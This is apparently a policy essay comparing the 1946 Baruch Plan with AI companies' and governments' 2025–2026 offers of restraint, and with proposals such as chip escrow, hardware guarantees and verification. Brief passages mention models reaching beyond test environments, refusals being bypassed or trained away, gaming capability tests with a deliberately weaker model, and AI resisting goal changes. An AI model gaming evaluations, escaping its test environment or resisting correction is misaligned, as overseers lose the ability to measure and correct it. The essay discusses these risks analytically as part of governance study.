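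Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism from inside the government. He told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs during most of the process. The United States was also testing bombs, and it exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on July 1, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

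The survey also posed a military danger to the Soviet Union. American planners had so little intelligence that they were struggling to choose targets there, and inspectors would have located the mines and plants for them. Several American generals favored preventive war in these years. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. An international staff did not offer much reassurance, since Skobel'tsyn expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

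The Americans also had a serious reason for the order of steps they proposed. They could not have hidden the destruction of their bombs or reversed it overnight, while a secret Soviet program might have gone unnoticed for years. Baruch argued in his December proposals, which Gromyko cabled to Moscow (Wilson Center, 1946), that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it from those that cheated. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

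### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about American motives. *The Baruch Plan*, a study that the House Foreign Affairs Committee sponsored in the early 1970s, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) treats Acheson's effort as a lost chance and suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if he had succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed their plan could work.

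Baruch's version has harsher critics. Shane Maddock, a historian of American nuclear policy, suggests that Baruch may have designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Others think he was only weakly committed to control, believed his terms were the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a compromise because he expected America to stay ahead for decades. Vanity may have mattered too, since Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Truman wrote to him in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

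The skeptics and those who think the offer was sincere may both be right, about different people and different months. The consultants of March 1946 meant what they wrote. By the middle of the year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope of agreement, and both it and Moscow were negotiating only for propaganda. Washington's response to the Soviet concessions that autumn is better evidence of its intentions than the terms of the offer, which a government hoping for a refusal could also have proposed. Baruch pushed for a vote instead of finding out how far the concessions went, which favors the skeptics, though the concessions were vague and left the veto in place.

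### The order of the steps

Even a sincere offer can fail if its steps come in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States valued its monopoly at 50 and a completed agreement at 60, so it would have signed in good faith. Learning the location of every Soviet mine and plant was worth another 20 to it, because of the advantage this would give in a war. After the survey, quitting would have been worth 70 and finishing only 60. A penalty of more than 10 for quitting would have kept it in, but nobody could have imposed one.

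Gromyko's order of steps would have shifted the problem to the United States. Once the Americans had destroyed their bombs, the Soviet Union could have finished its own in secret and become the only atomic power, which might have been worth far more to it than any agreement. In 1948 Moscow proposed that the ban and the controls take effect together. That would have formally ended the dispute over order, but the controls would have left mines and plants in national hands, and the Americans thought them too weak to detect cheating.

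Simultaneous steps are fairer only if both sides can undo them equally easily. If the United States had paused production during the survey, the Soviet Union would still have been more exposed, because a country can restart a bomb factory in a day but cannot hide a mine again after inspectors have mapped it. Washington could have matched the survey better by placing its bomb material in several other countries before the survey began. The consultants proposed spreading plants around the world on the same principle, but only late in their transition.

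Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because Stalin would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his survival, and the two countries had too many other quarrels. They think a bargain would have been easier if the countries had been roughly equal in both atomic and conventional forces, because each could then have given up similar things at the same time.

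They also list ways in which AI differs from atomic weapons. Private companies do most AI work, for instance, and outsiders may find it harder to verify. The difference that matters most for the order of steps is that the value of atomic weapons levels off once a country can strike back after any attack, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. An AI leader that promised to give up its advantage last might therefore face Patell and Guest's power shift problem. In the example, a lead worth 50 at signing could be worth 90 by the final step, and the leader would then quit even if it had learned nothing from the survey.

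## What AI leaders have offered in 2025 and 2026

Governments and AI companies made many offers of restraint in 2025 and 2026. Most concern how carefully a company builds and tests its systems, and a few concern what a government may do with those systems. None would end with a leader giving up its lead, whereas the American offer of 1946 was supposed to end with the United States giving up its bombs.

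For each of the main offers, the table shows what is written down, what the promise forbids, who could punish a breach, and whether the punishment would grow with the leader's advantage. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time.

| Offer | Written down? | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | Does the penalty grow with the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Yes, one page | Running frontier models without controls and audits | Nobody directly | No |
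| Trump-Xi statements (November 2026) | No joint text | Major military action by AI alone | Nobody | No |
| China's AI cooperation body (July 2025) | As a proposal | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Yes | Nothing definite | Nobody | No |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Yes | Selling the strongest models in Europe without managing severe risks | European Commission | Yes, with revenue |
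| Anthropic's training delay (November 2026) | In an essay | Starting its next large training run before January | Nobody directly | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In an essay | Using a new model at once to improve the next | Nobody directly | No |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | In an essay | General release until misuse filters improve | Nobody directly | No |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November 2026) | As a proposal | Nothing until rivals agree | Nobody yet | Undecided |

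### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Most of the accord's text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

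They also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this promise to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord had no dates until the White House published some on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, when each company will also "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

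The accord forbids very little. None of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, and the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them. Mascellino points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". But the signers accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense, so the accord could still lead to stronger rules.

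The accord requires more change from some signers than from others. OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so for them the accord mostly describes existing practice. Nvidia earns its money mainly from chips, which the four layers do not cover. xAI had done the least before and probably has the most to change. An auditor's fee is trivial for any of them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

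A public promise can still create a small tying-hands cost, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over deceptive statements and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that announced an audit and never held one would risk such a lawsuit, but it could probably avoid that risk by hiring a lenient auditor and shelving the report.

Trump signed too, but all the duties fall on the companies, so the American government gave up nothing. Its separate testing arrangements may even add to its power. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models for evaluation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A wider voluntary framework followed from an executive order of June 2. Three months later, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*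 (2026) was still calling on Trump to publish it, so outsiders could not judge its depth. Officials in Beijing may see early government access to the strongest American models more as preparation than as restraint.

### Human control of military AI

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

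The written record is less detailed. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account of the talks described the two countries keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found Bessent's version in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. President Biden and Xi's understanding two years earlier was better documented, as both governments' accounts of a meeting in Lima recorded that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity but rests on a television interview.

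Keeping the promise requires little of either government today. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and neither government has announced any wish to let AI start a major operation by itself. The words "involved" and "major" can also be interpreted broadly. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in an hour is involved in every decision but spends an average of 3.6 seconds on each.

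The United States does seem to value its freedom here, though. In February 2026 Pentagon officials demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. They denied wanting fully autonomous weapons, but they refused to let a supplier rule them out. Senator Connally took much the same position on the World Court in 1946, when he wanted the government to set its own limits even if it might never exceed them.

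Neither army could easily catch the other cheating, because a strike looks the same to its victim whether or not a person approved it. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side automated too, which might deter a government in peacetime. But in a war over Taiwan, if jamming cut the link between drones and their operators, the side that insisted on human approval could lose most of its drones, and the fear of later imitation would deter it much less.

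### China's proposal, the Paris Call and the European code

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. On the same occasion China published a thirteen-point action plan that covered computing infrastructure, open-source software and safety standards, among other things. Neither the proposal nor the plan limited what any country could build. Like Gromyko's offer in 1946, Li's would have asked more of the Americans than of his own country, because the organization was meant to share the technology and China trailed the United States in the strongest models. Outsiders would learn far more about China's commitment to sharing if it took the lead and kept sharing.

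The United States has taken the opposite position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the "rejection of global governance" as necessary for each country to control its own AI. That September, the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding, American-backed framework that encourages governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina the same month, opens with AI's promise for productivity, factories and small firms.

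The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, comes closer to a promise of restraint. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signer decide what it must do, as "such action as it deems necessary" does in the North Atlantic Treaty.

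The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only offer in the table backed by a regulator. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

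That cap grows with revenue, so if an AI developer's revenue rose from $50 billion to $500 billion, the largest possible fine would rise from $1.5 billion to $15 billion. But revenue is an imperfect measure of power, especially for a company that keeps its best models for its own use and earns little from them. A developer could also leave the European market, and the Commission cannot fine a government for what it does with AI.

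### Anthropic's delay, wait and hold

Anthropic announced three limits on itself on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to steer.

The first limit is a delay in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very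 substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Whether Anthropic gave up that much depends on what it had planned. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Downs and his colleagues asked the same question about arms treaties. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake delay, but only the company's schedule from before the decision could settle whether it had planned to stop pretraining anyway.

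Under the second limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Under the third, Anthropic will delay general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the first two would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians, which come from wide distributions:

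| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's other research continues, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect slightly. The waiting periods postpone them longer because they apply to every new generation of models, and delaying one generation also delays the next. The figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous.

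The forecast measures what others gain from the delay, not what Anthropic loses, and the two can differ widely. A six-week delay might send large customers to a competitor even if it moved the date of superhuman AI by only a weekend. Of the three measures, the hold on releases probably costs the most, because it keeps finished products off the market, while the 14-day wait only takes time. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the measures to cost little, win customers, or keep regulators away.

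Amodei thinks responsible conduct brings rewards. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Such rewards do not by themselves make restraint cheap, but they make it harder to interpret. Suppose a restrained company would announce a delay like this one 50 percent of the time, and an aggressive company would do so for publicity 30 percent of the time. An observer who started at even odds should then put the chance that Anthropic is restrained at about 63 percent.

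Anthropic has offered more than its American competitors, but Chinese officials have little reason to feel reassured by it. Amodei wants to slow down to build AI safely, but he also writes that authoritarian states must not build it first, and he supports keeping American export controls on China. A delay for security makes an accident or a theft less likely, but it is not a promise about how the United States would use a decisive lead.

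Critics who want more restraint also find the offer too small. Lifland argues that many years of slowdown are needed, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research now to negotiate with Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. If Amodei is wrong, a slowdown of a few weeks is a small concession.

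### OpenAI's capability limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

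Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual words of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in six reduces the perplexity to 6, so lower is better.

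Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model. It could also give the testers a version trained to predict slightly worse.

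OpenAI gives up nothing under its offer until other companies accept. The offer can still be sincere, because a company that expects to be overtaken if it stops alone has good reason to make its restraint conditional. OpenAI could show how much it is willing to give up by naming a specific limit. Suppose its best model has a perplexity of 6.0 and it plans to reach 5.5 next year. An agreement not to go below 5.0 without new safeguards would not affect that plan, but a limit of 5.7 would block it.

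Altman also said in September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. The company was raising huge sums privately at the time, so the postponement probably did not leave it short of cash.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies ask for rules only they can afford to follow, to keep smaller competitors out. If Sacks is right, a leader that campaigns for regulation is practicing cheap restraint that harms its rivals.

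Safety laws can favor large companies because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. If a law required audits that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 percent. A large company might welcome such a law even if it did nothing for safety.

But lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt the leading company most. His proposed 60- to 90-day wait would apply to a model with significantly greater capabilities than those before it. Companies catching up would seldom have such a model, so they could keep working while the leader waited.

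California's law counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Rules based on computing power alone could therefore miss some of the strongest systems, whatever their sponsors intended.

Anthropic's motives don't settle the matter, just as self-interest didn't refute Ikenberry's argument. Its conduct before any law exists is more informative. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone, so it has voluntarily accepted roughly a sixth to a quarter of the proposed wait. The gap suggests how much it fears losing ground by acting alone, and also shows that the proposal would burden Anthropic further.

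Sacks's own preference has a similar problem. Basu reports that he praised the White House Accord as a case of companies accepting responsibility. But the leading companies will write the accord's standards among themselves, and smaller competitors were not included.

### How earlier promises fared

How well companies have kept past promises offers some evidence, though it has the usual weakness of compliance records. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing and security, and nine more joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven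 scoring zero.

These scores partly measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well can score low if it says little about how. Easy and hard promises also count equally. It may still be significant that the weakest score was for security, which is expensive and invisible to customers.

OpenAI made a more costly promise in the same month, pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI that is smarter than people. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. In Quek's terms, the pledge was an installment cost with no penalty for stopping.

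In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and it decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

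Treaties often let a party respond when another party cheats, so the clause isn't unreasonable. But it applies after a rival's reckless release, which is exactly when OpenAI would lose customers by keeping strict safeguards. Public acknowledgment is the only penalty, and a company that could plausibly blame a competitor might not mind it much.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025, days before Anthropic activated a stricter level of protection for a new model, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude some threats from insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

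Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is a mild form of the power shift problem. The pledge was easy to make in 2023, when no model came near the threshold for pausing, and Anthropic withdrew it as models approached that threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model although nothing obliged it to, which is some evidence of restraint that compliance with a rule could not have provided. But voluntary restraint protects everyone else less than a rule would, because a company can stop whenever it likes.

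California has made such policies a little harder to ignore. Under state law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, a shorter notice period than the ABM Treaty had.

Other companies have mostly failed easier tests of restraint. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety document for it about three weeks later, which led sixty British politicians to accuse it of breaking a pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August. These lapses show how little a company loses by missing a deadline, though not that either company gave in to a great temptation.

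Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested its restraint. When officials demanded unrestricted lawful use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. The refusal won it admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But Anthropic could not have counted on that, and the government had made its threats explicit before the company refused.

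The same company dropped one limit and kept another in a single week. Competitors' progress had made the first limit a greater sacrifice each year, while the second gave competitors little advantage. A leader that accepts losses in one dispute may not accept them when its own lead is at stake.

### Where the hard cases are likely to arise

Hiring an auditor by December 31 is an easy case for every signer of the White House Accord, so meeting that deadline will reveal almost nothing about them, though each party has a plausible hard case ahead.

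| Party | A hard case |
|---|---|
| United States | Jamming cuts off its drones in a major war, and they would fight better without human approval |
| China | The same in its own forces, or it takes the lead in AI and its proposed organization asks it to share |
| Paris Call governments | Outside testing would delay a national company's launch |
| Anthropic | January arrives, security is not ready, and a rival releases a stronger model |
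| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards and takes its customers |
| Google and Meta | An auditor fails a model days before it goes into products that billions of people use |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | An auditor fails a model after Musk has announced its launch date |
| Nvidia | A new standard would stop it selling chips to a customer whose models failed an audit |

In the military cases, evidence of how strong the temptation was may stay secret for decades. Companies leave more evidence, such as launch plans, sales forecasts and auditors' reports, and outside evaluators at Anthropic now have some access to what its employees see. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so it also has to publish its revenue every quarter. By the middle of 2027, those figures should give a first indication of whether the hold on releases reduced its sales.

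## Commitments that an AI leader would find costly to break

A leader that broke its word on the offers of 2025 and 2026 would lose almost nothing, apart from the European Union's fines. Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements, in which a promise would be hard to break or the leader would lose something valuable by breaking it. Patell and Guest collect most of these proposals. They call the boldest ones speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

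| Arrangement | What the leader pledges | Who holds it | What triggers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips housed abroad | Many of its AI chips | The host country | An attack that threatens a rival's survival |
| Other escrow | Money or other assets | A third party | The same |
| Automatic penalty | Weapons, AI systems or their power supply | A technical trigger | Evidence of an American first strike |
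| Built-in limits | Its ability to attack with AI or certain weapons | The device or model | None: the forbidden use fails |
| War powers law | The president's freedom to act alone | Congress | Force without consultation |

### Chips and other assets in foreign hands

In an escrow, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. If the leader got the asset back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack afterward. Patell and Guest suggest setting the return date well after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI. Rivals would then have a period of relative safety to catch up or negotiate.

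Chips largely avoid this problem, because the leader could keep them abroad indefinitely and still use them. It would house them in a country it has little control over and run its models there remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement might cost the leader little while it kept its word and a great deal if it did not, which is the kind of cost that makes a commitment credible in the signaling model.

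The pledge would have to grow, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If the leader placed a fifth of its computing power abroad and its total then doubled at that rate, the deposit would fall to little more than 1 percent of the total after two years. The leader would have to promise a share of its computing power, not a fixed amount, and keep adding chips. If it stopped adding them, rivals would at least have a warning.

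Money has the same weakness, since wealth created by AI could make a huge sum trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. But the threat of losing such artifacts would probably not deter a government set on dominating the world.

A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. Spreading the chips over several countries would make a simultaneous strike even harder. But the host must be willing to make an enemy of the strongest state in the world, and an ally that depended on American protection might hesitate. China would not hesitate, but it might try to steal the models running on the chips, and American export controls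 exist partly to keep such chips out of China.

### Penalties that need no vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a precedent for a penalty that the violator's allies cannot block. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that vote to bring the sanctions back, but could not use its veto to protect Iran.

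On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, and Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* lists Britain, France and the United States among those opposed. The UN announced that six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from the evening of September 27, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025).

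The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, even though Russia and China voted to keep the relief. But it penalized a state far weaker than those imposing the penalty. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions on Iran, and the resolution did not penalize it for doing so. Sanctions also need governments to apply them, and Russia and China rejected the restored ones. Iran responded by moving to suspend an agreement with international nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, so the penalty made any later breach harder to detect.

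Patell and Guest imagine a version that doesn't depend on another government. If sensors detected an American first strike, an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation, a switch might cut the power to crucial military data centers. No one would have to collect a debt from a state that had just become dominant, but there would be a risk of false alarms. If the chance of one were 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about a third.

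A rival could also fake the evidence to disarm the United States. Fooling radar or seismic sensors may be easier than forging an authenticated message. Washington would therefore want an override, which it could also use to cancel the penalty after a real attack. Locking the systems for only a month would limit the damage from a mistake but would also deter less.

### Limits inside AI systems and weapons

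A developer can write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document describing how its model should behave. The model should then refuse to help conquer another state. But users often get around such refusals, and anyone who holds the model's weights can cheaply train them away. The state making the promise might well hold the weights, so Patell and Guest treat this measure more as a signal of intent than as a guarantee.

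They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorized use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes. A limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to build than a ban on first strikes, because the weapon would have to detect only its location, not determine who started the war. Either limit would reassure rivals only if it covered a large part of the American arsenal and they could check that nobody had removed it.

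Other proposals build the limit into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the AI chip is used and can block forbidden uses. Its designers expect early versions to compromise on security. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of agreement that could use such chips.

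In one kind of commitment, the chips enforce rules that change only if all or most member governments sign the update. No government could leave overnight, because it would first have to produce unrestricted chips, which would take far longer than the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In the other kind, the chips only produce trustworthy records of what they have done, and each government responds to a breach by abandoning the limits itself.

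Aarne and Petrie think the second, looser agreement would probably be more stable. A government that secretly found a flaw in the rule-enforcing chips could remove the limits on its own chips and then refuse to sign any change, leaving the others bound. Under an agreement that relied only on records, the others could resume work as soon as they detected cheating. The stricter agreement would be safer only if a cheater could win a decisive advantage very quickly, perhaps within hours, which they find implausible at present.

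Under any of these limits, a system that refuses to help with conquest may still help build a later system that does not refuse. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to help build an unrestricted one. Nobody knows how to make that work reliably, and a system that resisted changes to its goals would also be harder to correct if its makers had made a mistake. Even a system that never helped with an attack could contribute to research that someone else turned into a weapon. Blocking that research as well would take away much of what makes advanced AI valuable.

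### Congress and the use of force

Under the War Powers Resolution, an American president who uses force without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Presidents have found ways around these limits. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". Patell and Guest propose requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, which would make a surprise attack more politically damaging for the president.

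The wording of such a law would determine whether it covered attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill on consultation covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within a day. Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and renew that limit after 180 days. Patell and Guest suggest ending the renewals and informing more committees.

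Domestic legal limits on the president are the most practical of these arrangements because they need no new technology or foreign enforcement. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on tariffs suggests that such limits can hold against a president. But Congress could repeal them before an attack, and a rival cannot see whether the president has briefed eight people in secret.

### What outsiders can verify now

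Limits on AI systems reassure a rival only if the rival can check the systems it knows about and rule out hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. New chips are easier to track, because a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and the machines and memory needed to produce them.

They cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips,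 but may miss smaller ones. If the 3.36 million chips are comparable to H100s, they would fill more than 300 data centers of 10 megawatts each.

Ansari rates how ready twenty hardware-based methods are. Inspectors can already visit data centers, and utilities can measure the power they use. Software can recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. The least mature methods are the ones most needed for treaties, including chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

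A treaty might also have to restrict research, which is harder to track than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers still need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, so a government could monitor both. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, in which case monitoring a few hundred scientists would reveal less.

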